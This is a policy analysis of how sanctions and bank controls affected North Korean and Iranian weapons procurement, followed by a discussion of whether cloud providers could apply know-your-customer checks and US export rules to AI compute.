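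Sanctions made it riskier for Chinese firms to deal with North Korea, but many asked for higher commissions instead of withdrawing. The higher fees attracted more capable Chinese companies, which could finance deals themselves and hire other firms to handle the shipping. In a hypothetical case, a broker charges 10 per cent to deliver a $300,000 machine tool and fills half of his orders. After new sanctions the going rate rises to 40 per cent, which attracts an established trading company that fills nine orders out of ten. North Korea pays only on delivery, so each tool now costs it $420,000 instead of $330,000, an increase of 27 per cent, but it gets 80 per cent more tools from the same number of orders.

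In this example, sanctions raise the buyer's costs but don't prevent the purchase. A poor buyer might respond to the higher price by ordering less, but weapons are probably the last thing the North Korean government would cut. It can also easily afford a $120,000 commission with its income from cryptocurrency theft.

Payment on delivery also helps hide the purchase. The Chinese company pays the manufacturer with its own money, and most of the North Korean payment comes only at the end. A bank that becomes suspicious of that payment can still help investigators, but by then the machine tool has already arrived.

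North Korean buyers had adapted in other ways. They used to make day trips across the border to China, but later moved there with their families and learned the market. They often had diplomatic credentials that let them stay for years. They also kept money from coal sales in China and used it to pay for purchases there, so the payments need not cross a border.

It is less certain how much of this change the sanctions caused. China's economy was growing rapidly, and its premier signed agreements in Pyongyang in 2009, signalling to Chinese companies that trade with North Korea was acceptable. Foreign manufacturers had set up in China, which made useful goods easier to obtain. Better middlemen would probably have appeared anyway. The defectors could explain how purchases worked, but their accounts cannot show how many would have succeeded without sanctions.

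Park and Walsh wanted to keep pursuing denial. They expected parts of the programme to keep needing foreign goods, and they stressed how few North Korean buyers there were. A researcher who identifies a few dozen agents can trace many of their Chinese partners, so exposing the network looks more promising than waiting for banks to recognise individual payments.

### A hard target

*Hard Target* (Haggard and Noland 2016) combined trade data, surveys of Chinese and South Korean firms that did business in North Korea, and a history of the nuclear negotiations. It found that sanctions had little effect on North Korea's behaviour and did not bring the country back to serious nuclear talks.

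Two main reasons may explain why sanctions had limited effect on North Korea's weapons programme. First, the regime can shift the hardship onto ordinary people. It survived a famine in the 1990s that killed perhaps 3 to 5 per cent of the population, and other countries are unlikely to agree on sanctions nearly as severe. Second, China feared a North Korean collapse more than it feared the weapons. As other countries cut their trade, North Korea's business shifted to China, where the authorities scrutinised it less.

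Haggard and Noland are almost as pessimistic about rewards. In the "Leap Year Deal" of 29 February 2012, the United States obtained a modest and reversible freeze on the nuclear and missile programmes. North Korea launched a satellite that April, and the deal collapsed. The failure of sanctions on North Korea is therefore not evidence that offering aid or trade would have worked better.

Financial pressure sometimes brought North Korea to negotiate over money. In 2013 it returned to talks about the Kaesong industrial zone, an important source of foreign currency, after South Korea showed it was willing to close the zone permanently. The freezing of North Korean funds at Banco Delta Asia had a similar effect. But North Korea carried out its first nuclear test while those funds were frozen. It shut down its reactor at Yongbyon in July 2007, after getting the money back, and the wider agreement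 had broken down by 2009.

Haggard and Noland finished their manuscript before the harshest sanctions came. The National Committee on North Korea describes the UN measures adopted during the tests of 2016 and 2017 as near-comprehensive. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to close facilities at Yongbyon if the United States agreed to lift most of the recent UN sanctions, but the Americans considered the offer too small and refused. Kim's request is the best evidence that the sanctions gave Washington some leverage, though nobody knows whether he would have kept his side of the deal. *Effect of Sanctions on the DPRK*, a later assessment by Ryder, Ham and Park, still concludes that sanctions appear to have had little if any effect on the nuclear programme.

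### Countries that never started

Iran and North Korea may be the wrong places to look for success. Miller, a political scientist, argues that nonproliferation sanctions work mainly by discouraging governments from starting a weapons programme. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, used three kinds of evidence:

- a statistical analysis of countries around the world from 1950 to 2000;
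- a new data set of cases in which the United States imposed nonproliferation sanctions;
- case studies of the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear weapons programmes.

In the late 1970s, Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by writing penalties into law. Miller found that fewer countries pursued nuclear weapons after that, and that countries that depended on the United States for trade and security were less likely to pursue them. The sanctions that Washington did impose rarely stopped a programme already under way.

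Both findings can be true because of a selection problem. A government that would suffer badly from sanctions has good reason not to start a weapons programme, so it never appears on a list of sanctioned countries. The governments on the list are mostly those that expected to withstand the pressure.

Suppose 20 governments would pursue a nuclear weapon if they faced no penalty. Fifteen depend heavily on American trade and protection, and five do not. Once the threat of sanctions is credible, 12 of the 15 decide against pursuing a weapon. The other three start a programme because they doubt the United States will impose sanctions, and stop when it does. The five independent governments start programmes and continue them under sanctions.

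Suppose a sanctions policy keeps 15 of 20 governments from getting a weapon, including 12 that never had to be sanctioned. Its success rate is 75 per cent. A researcher who studies only the eight sanctioned countries would miss those 12 and find three successes, or 38 per cent.

Sanctions can also stop a programme that has already begun if the government behind it depends on the United States and did not expect to be punished. Miller draws this conclusion from studies of Taiwan and Pakistan in the doctoral thesis *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014). North Korea, by contrast, had almost no American trade to lose and had lived under American sanctions for decades, so we can infer little from its defiance about how South Korea or Turkey would respond to the same threat.

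The selection argument needs independent evidence, because the success rate among sanctioned countries would be low whether the threat of sanctions had deterred other countries or deterred nobody. Miller therefore compares dependent countries with independent ones, and the years before the American laws with the years after.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also came into force in 1970, and in the middle of the decade the main exporters of nuclear technology began to coordinate their controls. In Saunders, Coe and colleagues' (2019) discussion of Miller's later book, Julia Macdonald uses those export controls to show how hard it is to separate American policy from other developments at the time. Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which also wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Both reviewers still find Miller's main argument about sanctions convincing.

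A success rate also leaves out any harm a policy does. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) considers inadvertent risks as well as the possibility of success. For example, a threat of sanctions could persuade a hostile government that it needs a weapon sooner.

Miller's evidence applies only in part to financial measures, because his idea of dependence includes American troops and military aid. The possible loss of American protection would have worried Taiwan's leaders far more than difficulties with bank transfers.

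It applies even less to the FATF. The FATF called for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea long after both had started their programmes, and its published criteria for listing do not include starting one. A finance minister whose government was considering a weapons programme would have reason to fear American sanctions but little reason to expect blacklisting, because the government's partners would have to agree to it.

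For threats to work, the target must also believe that complying will bring relief. Miller's 2019 essay for CNAS warns that the United States has punished several adversaries even after they limited their programmes. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003, and eight years later Washington backed the air campaign that helped overthrow its government. A leader who expects sanctions whatever he does has less reason to limit his weapons programme.

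### How Iran pays for missile parts

*Iran's hidden web of military agencies* (Finch, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a Reuters investigation published in October 2026, provides the most detailed recent evidence on procurement. It identified more than 5,000 agencies that share an address with Iran's defence ministry and have names beginning with MOD. The network has imported at least $2 billion of military goods since January 2025, including explosives, rocket fuel ingredients and heavy trucks that can carry missile launchers. Much of this came from China, Russia and Germany, according to the import data.

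For 97 per cent of the shipments that the reporters reviewed, the data said that the parties had settled "without currency transfer". This sounds like barter, but Reuters describes something else. Iran sells oil abroad, and trusted agents keep the proceeds in foreign banks and use them to buy what Iran needs. A typical purchase might go like this:

1. A front company outside Iran sells Iranian oil to a refinery, which pays into the company's account at a foreign bank.
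2. An MOD agency in Tehran asks for $1 million worth of truck engines.
3. The front company pays the manufacturer from the same account.
4. The engines travel to Iran, where the import record shows no transfer of currency.

Banks handled both payments in this example, but no money entered or left Iran. Most of the checks that banks apply to Iran would have missed them. A country score works only if Iran appears in the payment, and name screening works only if the company is on a list. Reuters found no evidence that Western governments had designated any of the numbered agencies. The FATF's restrictions on correspondent relationships with Iranian banks would not have helped either, because no Iranian bank took part.

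The bank that holds the front company's account has the best chance of noticing that the company is a front. Its staff could ask who owns the company and where the oil came from, which are ordinary customer checks that the FATF's standards require in every country. Controls on Iranian military purchases therefore depend heavily on bank supervision in the places where the agents keep their money, and less on how strictly the rest of the world treats Iranian banks.

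Bank controls had some effect on Iran. It would presumably rather pay its suppliers directly than trust agents abroad with its oil money, because agents charge fees and sometimes steal. Most of the agencies date from 2013, when sanctions had cut Iran's oil income, which suggests that Iran built the network in response to the pressure. As in North Korea's case, the resulting system probably cost more to run but was also hard to stop.

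The investigation has several limits:

- The figures don't quite fit together. EconoTimes' *Reuters Links Iran Defense-Linked Agency to $2.3 Billion in Hardware Imports* (2026) points out that Reuters gave $2.3 billion for one agency alone and did not reconcile it with the total for the network.
- Reuters cross-checked only part of some 19,000 import records. It worked with an Israeli-American consultancy and used some documents from WikiIran, a website whose operators oppose the Iranian government. Two of the experts consulted said that they had found its data accurate in the past.
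- The 97 per cent is a share of shipments, so it could be higher or lower by value.
- Import records show what arrived. They do not show orders that Iran had to cancel because a bank or a supplier refused, so they cannot measure denial.

The goods also went mainly to missile and drone programmes. Missiles can deliver nuclear weapons, but the records contain no information on whether Iran obtained centrifuge parts.

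Imports of roughly $100 million a month are hard to reconcile with a US Treasury spokeswoman's statement to Reuters that the United States had "severed the regime's economic lifelines". Banks failed to stop these goods, and many of them also got past an American naval blockade.

The investigation supports the case for exposure. Reporters found the network largely through bank, company and customs records. For instance, the telephone numbers of 91 agencies matched those of Revolutionary Guard personnel with accounts at Bank Sepah, a state bank under UN sanctions. Governments can now add the agencies to sanctions lists, but Iran can rename them, so the agents abroad and their bank accounts are probably more useful targets.

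### Separating the FATF from other sanctions

There is very little evidence of how the FATF's own measures affected either programme. The FATF acted against both countries only after the UN and the United States had imposed sanctions, and its strictest demands on North Korea repeated Security Council orders. Miller's data set covers American sanctions, while Haggard and Noland discuss the combined pressure from the UN, the United States, South Korea and others.

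Iran between 2018 and 2021 offers the best chance to compare the effects of American and FATF measures, because they started at different times. The United States restored its sanctions in 2018, and Iran first exceeded the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal in July 2019. At that point the FATF had only asked countries to examine the branches and subsidiaries of Iranian banks more closely, so its full countermeasures cannot explain Iran's decision. The FATF restored those countermeasures in February 2020, and Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent 14 months later.

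Nothing in this sequence suggests that the countermeasures slowed enrichment, but too much else happened in those 14 months to conclude that they had no effect. The pandemic hit Iran's economy, assassins killed the scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's parliament ordered more enrichment, and the United States elected a president who wanted to return to the deal.

The effect of financial measures on Iran's weapons programmes is still hard to test. Rudaw's report on the October 2026 listing describes an Iranian economy under strain from war, sanctions and the naval blockade of its oil exports. If Iran buys fewer missile parts next year, any of these would be a more likely explanation than the FATF's four named countermeasures.

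Researchers could learn more from individual purchases than from national totals. They would need records of the payments banks refused, the reasons the banks gave, and what the buyers did next, but banks keep such records confidential. If a bank with no American business refused an Iranian front company because of the FATF blacklist, and the company did not find another bank, that would be good evidence that the blacklist had an effect independent of US sanctions.

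## Could cloud providers do for compute what banks do for money?

Developers of the most capable AI models need compute, the processing power to train and run them. A large training run can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months, and many developers rent the chips from cloud providers because building a data centre is so expensive. Some researchers have therefore proposed making cloud providers gatekeepers, private firms that the law can require to refuse wrongdoers a service they need.

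### Know-your-customer checks for compute

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require know-your-customer checks, taken directly from banking, for very large purchases of compute. These checks verify who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. They were meant partly to close a gap in US export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American chips but not from renting them through the cloud. Egan and Heim also expected the checks to give the government early notice of dangerous models under development in the United States.

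Their scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. The government sets a limit in total operations, at first around the amount used to train GPT-4, then a leading model. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can easily convert a customer's bill into operations.
2. The provider identifies any customer who will pass the limit. It records the directors and the beneficial owners, including their nationality and home address, checks them against official registries, and asks what the compute is for.
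3. It keeps watching usage, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the limit. A customer who reaches the limit unchecked loses access.
4. It reports high-risk customers to the government. Warning signs include unclear funding, a place on a US sanctions or export-control list, and a base in a country on the FATF's blacklist.

Egan and Heim preferred these checks to a ban on Chinese customers, which they feared would take business from American providers and push China to rely on its own chips. They also saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, while a seller cannot recall an exported chip.

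Reporting rules for cloud providers could run into two problems that American banking rules did. Regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Customers also split transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice called structuring, and a cloud customer could split a training run in the same way.

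Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, went beyond identity checks. They wanted providers to protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules by withholding compute. They judged some of these tasks much easier than others:

| Task | Feasible in 2024? |
|---|---|
| Identify a large customer | Likely, with rigorous checks |
| Recognise large-scale training | Likely |
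| Estimate how many operations a customer used | Yes |
| Check the training data | Not without seeing the customer's code or data |
| Cut off a customer | Yes, and providers already do it |
| Block one particular model | Not without seeing the customer's code or data |

A provider can tell that a customer is training a very large model, but not whether the model will help design weapons or translate novels. Heim and colleagues suggest that where rules require developers to notify the government before a large training run, the provider can ask for proof of notification before giving access to the chips, and leave officials to judge the model.

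### A FATF for AI

Customers facing strict checks in one country could switch to providers in another. Egan and Heim called for an intergovernmental body like the FATF to align standards and share information about risks. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation with a wider remit, modelled on the FATF and the UN agencies for aviation and shipping.

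Their International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies. It would examine whether a country had adopted the agreed rules and could enforce them, probably with a test of results like the FATF's Immediate Outcomes. In the version they sketch, each country would license:

- models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations;
- firms that train models with large amounts of compute;
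- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not serve unlicensed developers.

Trager and colleagues' plan is stricter about penalties than the FATF, which leaves most governments to decide how to restrict dealings with a listed country. Certified countries would ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them chips. A government might have to write these bans into its own law to be certified. Enforcement would then be the default, and avoiding it would take political effort.

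The import ban looks like the weakest part. Customs officers can stop a crate of chips, but they cannot tell whether an engineer designed a car part with a model from an uncertified country. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to evolve.

The politics would be at least as difficult. FATF members could not agree to list Russia, and an AI body that included the United States and China would find it hard to decertify either. Trager and colleagues accept that the major powers' interests diverge more on AI than on aviation or atomic energy. They suggest giving more influence to states with advanced AI industries, and perhaps starting with a small group of countries. Such a group could agree sooner, but unless its members controlled the supply of chips, the countries most attractive to evaders could stay outside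 without serious consequences.

### American rules on rented chips

For years US export law did not cover rented compute. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, advised in 2009 that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to its rules. It repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein.

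The first attempt to make providers identify their customers came from cybersecurity policy. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to require US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders. The order also let the department restrict accounts from particular countries, much as Section 311 lets the Treasury restrict correspondent accounts. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a requirement that providers report foreign customers who train highly capable models.

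In January 2024 the department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. It would have required providers to run an identification programme for foreign customers but not American ones. The department had not completed the rule when Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The revocation did not affect the 2021 order, but providers still had no final rule on what to check.

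A week before the revocation, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set out controls on the chips themselves. It required licences for advanced chips almost worldwide, limited how much computing power many countries could import, and gave approved data centre operators their own allowances. Approved operators would have had to meet baseline security obligations from 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*.

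The diffusion rule also raised the question of which company should be responsible for a data centre. One firm may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may control who logs in. In its questions and answers on the rule, BIS told the owner of the chips to apply for approval.

Most of the rule's duties were to begin on 15 May 2025, but that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It also warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew a cloud provider would train models for a Chinese party to use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. To apply that test, a provider would have to know the purpose of the training, which is what it is least likely to know.

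In January 2026 BIS began to consider some sales of advanced chips to China case by case. The rule requires the buyer to have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures against unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). The exporter must describe those procedures to BIS and list the intended remote users in China and several other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. An American exporter thus depends on a Chinese data centre's checks, much as a New York bank depends on a Kathmandu bank's.

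The withdrawal of the diffusion rule had caused confusion about older controls. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, exporters had needed a licence since November 2023 to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips went to an office elsewhere. Quartz (2026) described doubts about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that the licence requirement still applied. BIS let "bona fide" data centre operators keep using the chips they already had, but did not define the term (Holland & Knight, 2026).

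### The rule of November 2026

BIS extended its controls to rented chips on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on chip sales. It credited the text to the National Security Council and the Treasury, the department that had used banks against North Korea two decades earlier.

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain foreign companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China and all three countries on the FATF's blacklist. Under US export law, an exporter counts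 as knowing if it is aware of a high probability that the chips will be used this way, so ignoring obvious signs is no defence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is calculated by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when Egan and Heim wrote, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s.

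The rule has several features that make it harder to avoid:

- Data centres that share work over a network as a single system count as one.
- An operator that already has the chips needs a licence if it later starts serving Chinese customers above the limit, even if it took no part in the original sale.
- Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

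In practice, a provider has to find out where each large customer has its headquarters, who ultimately owns it and how much compute it uses. It doesn't have to ask what the customer is training. The rule is therefore closer to the FATF's measures against whole countries than to an asset freeze on a weapons buyer. It doesn't cover a dangerous American or Indian developer, even though a harmless Chinese translation service can exceed the limit.

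Congress may put such controls into law. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. Congress was also weighing stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill at the start of December 2026, according to The Washington Sun. A law would give providers more certainty than a BIS rule, since BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule after only four months.

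### One training run, six providers

To see what these limits would catch, suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Biden order required reports. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

On 30,000 chips the run takes about 96 days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $139 million.

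A single provider could hardly overlook this customer. If Egan and Heim's limit were 10²⁶ operations, the customer would trigger the warnings on days 49 and 78. The provider would notice the customer much earlier, though, because the customer would have to negotiate an order for 30,000 chips with the provider's sales staff.

Now suppose the developer sets up six companies, and each rents 5,000 H100s from a different provider. Each provider carries out a sixth of the run, about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

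| Rule | Limit | What each provider sees |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme, set at the Biden order's level | 10²⁶ operations | 17% of the limit, too little for a warning |
| Trager and colleagues' licence for models | 10²⁴ operations | A customer over the limit on the sixth day |
| Trager and colleagues' licence for data centres | About 1,000 chips | A data centre that needs a licence from the start |
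| The November 2026 rule | 12 million units for covered foreign companies | 79 million units, more than six times the limit |

A developer could get around a high limit by splitting the run across providers, but not a low one. To stay below the November limit with H100s, the developer would need about 40 providers with 750 chips each, and BIS might still treat their data centres as linked.

But the November limit applies only if the provider knows that the customer is Chinese. Each of the six providers sees a company name, a bill of about $23 million, a number of chips and the hours they ran, but not the other five contracts. If the six companies are shells in Dubai with a hidden owner in Shanghai, each provider knows little more about its customer than the Malaysian bank knew about the firm that bought a machine tool for North Korea.

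A provider might also notice the traffic between clusters. Chips that train the same model have to exchange results, which is why developers prefer one tightly connected cluster. Six separate clusters would have to send each other a lot of data. The developer could make them exchange results less often, but this may make training less efficient.

Providers could also compare customer lists. Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, and want the government to publish guidance. They mention private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. It would miss a customer using six companies with different names unless the providers also compared owners. Heim and colleagues want standard reports from all providers, so that somebody can add up a developer's total compute use. No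 rule like the travel rule for crypto exchanges yet applies to computing work.

### Banks and clouds compared

Six conditions helped to make banks useful to sanctions enforcers. Cloud providers meet some of them better than banks do.

| Condition | Banks | Cloud providers |
|---|---|---|
| **Few providers** | Thousands worldwide, but far fewer clear dollars in New York | A small number can host the largest training runs |
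| **Visible activity** | Names and amounts, but rarely the goods | Chips, hours and probably the type of work, but not its purpose |
| **A list or threshold** | UN and national sanctions lists | US export lists, a headquarters test and limits on compute |
| **Liability** | Penalties of up to nearly $9 billion | Penalties under export law, with a rule on rented chips only since November 2026 |
| **A shared standard with peer review** | FATF Recommendations and mutual evaluations | None |
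| **Leverage over outsiders** | Access to dollars | Access to American chips |

The small number of customers is probably the greatest advantage. Suppose that 200 customers worldwide rent enough compute to matter and five of them are fronts. If checks correctly flag four of the five and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the others, they flag about 14 customers, few enough for an investigator to visit them all. Nearly three in ten of those flagged are fronts, compared with about one in 3,000 in Brewer's example of bank screening, even though the error rate for honest customers is ten times as high here.

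Cloud providers also have more time to act than banks do. A bank usually can't stop a bad payment once it has cleared, whereas a provider can cut off a 96-day training run in the tenth week. The developer may keep the partly trained model, but would need more compute to finish training it.

Unlike a bank that earns a small fee on a shipment of medicine, a cloud provider with a $23 million contract can easily afford a lawyer's opinion on the buyer. But the contract also gives the provider a strong reason to accept a doubtful explanation. Penalties would have to be large enough to outweigh that incentive, and BIS has not had time to show whether it will impose them.

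Washington's leverage over foreign providers comes from the chips. BIS claims authority over covered chips wherever they are, and the November rule applies even after a manufacturer has built them into a foreign product. But unlike a bank cut off from dollars, a data centre cut off from new chips can keep working with its old ones, which stay useful for years. The threat of a cutoff works best on providers that want to expand, and it will weaken if Chinese manufacturers can offer comparable chips.

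The lack of peer review would matter most in countries with little interest in enforcement. Nobody can question data centre operators in Johor or Dubai about their customers the way FATF assessors question banks, so a government could pass a strict law and never enforce it. Even the United States would struggle at first because, as Egan and Heim warn, providers understand the technology much better than regulators do.

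### Owned clusters and foreign providers

A developer that owns its chips has no outside provider to check it. This is a serious gap, since some leading AI companies run their own data centres. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to internal use, so that a company cannot escape them by saying it has no customers, but the company would then be reporting on itself. An independent inspector could reduce the conflict of interest, but the scheme would look more like factory inspection than banking.

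States are even harder to monitor. A government that trains a model for its military in its own data centre will not report itself to Washington, just as North Korea can make plutonium at home without a bank. Controls on chip sales are the main tool against such a government, and Trager and colleagues propose exploring a registry of who owns advanced chips. Checks on rented compute would support these controls by closing one way around them.

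Small providers are less of a problem than small banks, because a small data centre cannot host a run that needs 30,000 chips. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide had the power supply for a large training run. American companies owned most of them, and only a minority contained AI chips. That range was already wide in 2023, and a government would need a much better count before it could supervise these data centres. Resellers also make supervision harder, because a provider may know which company signed the contract but not which one is using the chips.

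### Falling compute needs

Better methods let developers achieve the same result with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years. A Chinese company with 750 H100s, just under the November limit, could then train it in about four months instead of more than ten years.

Egan and Heim answer that the government should review the limit regularly and could lower it as methods improve. They note that society may also learn to manage a given ability, which would justify a higher limit. But a lower limit would cover many more customers, including researchers with modest budgets. Each alert would be less likely to be genuine, and a provider with thousands of customers to check would face a task more like a bank's.

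A limit on training also does not cover people who only run a finished model. Trager and colleagues note that using a model takes much less compute than building one, so a user who has obtained a copy could do harm without ordering much compute. The November rule partly avoids this problem because it is based on computing capacity, regardless of how the customer uses it, but 750 chips are still enough to run many copies of a model.

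### Customer privacy

Cloud customers trust providers with trade secrets and personal data, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which prevents the provider from seeing what a customer does. Egan and Heim reply, correctly for the basic limit, that their scheme needs only identity documents and figures that providers already use for billing.

Heim and colleagues' longer list of possible duties also covers changes in usage patterns, the location of internet addresses and large flows of data to or from a country of concern. The provider, and potentially the US government, can learn a good deal about a customer's business from this information without seeing its code. Heim and colleagues recognise that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell to foreign governments. A ministry in Paris or Delhi may accept its bank screening payments but object to its cloud provider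 reporting computing projects to Washington.

Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually let customers prove particular facts, such as which tests they ran on a model, without revealing anything else, but they say this requires more research. Until the technology is ready, stricter verification would mean less privacy.

### Universities and poorer countries

Cloud providers could turn away honest foreign researchers, much as banks reject lawful Iranian business. Egan and Heim list, as a possible warning sign, a director or senior manager who is currently affiliated with a research institution in a country of concern. A cautious provider might refuse any laboratory where someone holds a joint appointment in Beijing.

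Egan and Heim's main safeguard is a high limit. They expect most customers to use either far less compute than the limit or far more. A university that ran 500 of the example's chips for a year would use about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 6 per cent of a 10²⁶ limit, and would not face the checks. Trager and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ would catch a developer who split a run among six providers, but it would also require the university to get a licence if it spent as little as two months on one model.

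The November rule burdens some countries more directly. BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers would divert them. According to Morrison Foerster, qualifying users with American headquarters are exempt, although the exporter must report the transaction. A supplier therefore needs a licence to ship these chips to a university in São Paulo, but may not need one to ship them to an American company's data centre nearby. This could make Brazilian researchers more dependent on American cloud providers.

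Poorer countries would also struggle to supervise providers. Trager and colleagues propose that their international organisation inspect companies for governments that ask for help, leaving punishment to those governments. The FATF has no comparable inspection service for banks. Such a service could make certification affordable, but a country might hesitate to give foreign inspectors access to its main data centres.

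### Industry and China

Some of the largest companies favour know-your-customer checks, including Microsoft, which called for them in 2023, before Egan and Heim's paper. Microsoft can afford the staff, and the checks may help it compete with smaller rivals that would find them expensive. Egan and Heim argue that applying the checks only above a high compute threshold would keep costs low, because few providers and customers would be affected. They contrast this with the financial industry, which spent an estimated $274 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022.

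Companies have been less welcoming to export controls that cost them sales. They helped bring down the diffusion rule, and they can comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the limit and how linked data centres are added up to be important issues. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the compute for Chinese customers separate. That would help an operator show that it is below the limit and help BIS see who uses which chips.

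China's Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The rule threatens Chinese developers' access to chips they cannot freely buy. The more a developer depends on rented chips, the more the rule can slow it down, and the more it will pay for a shell company to hide where it is from.
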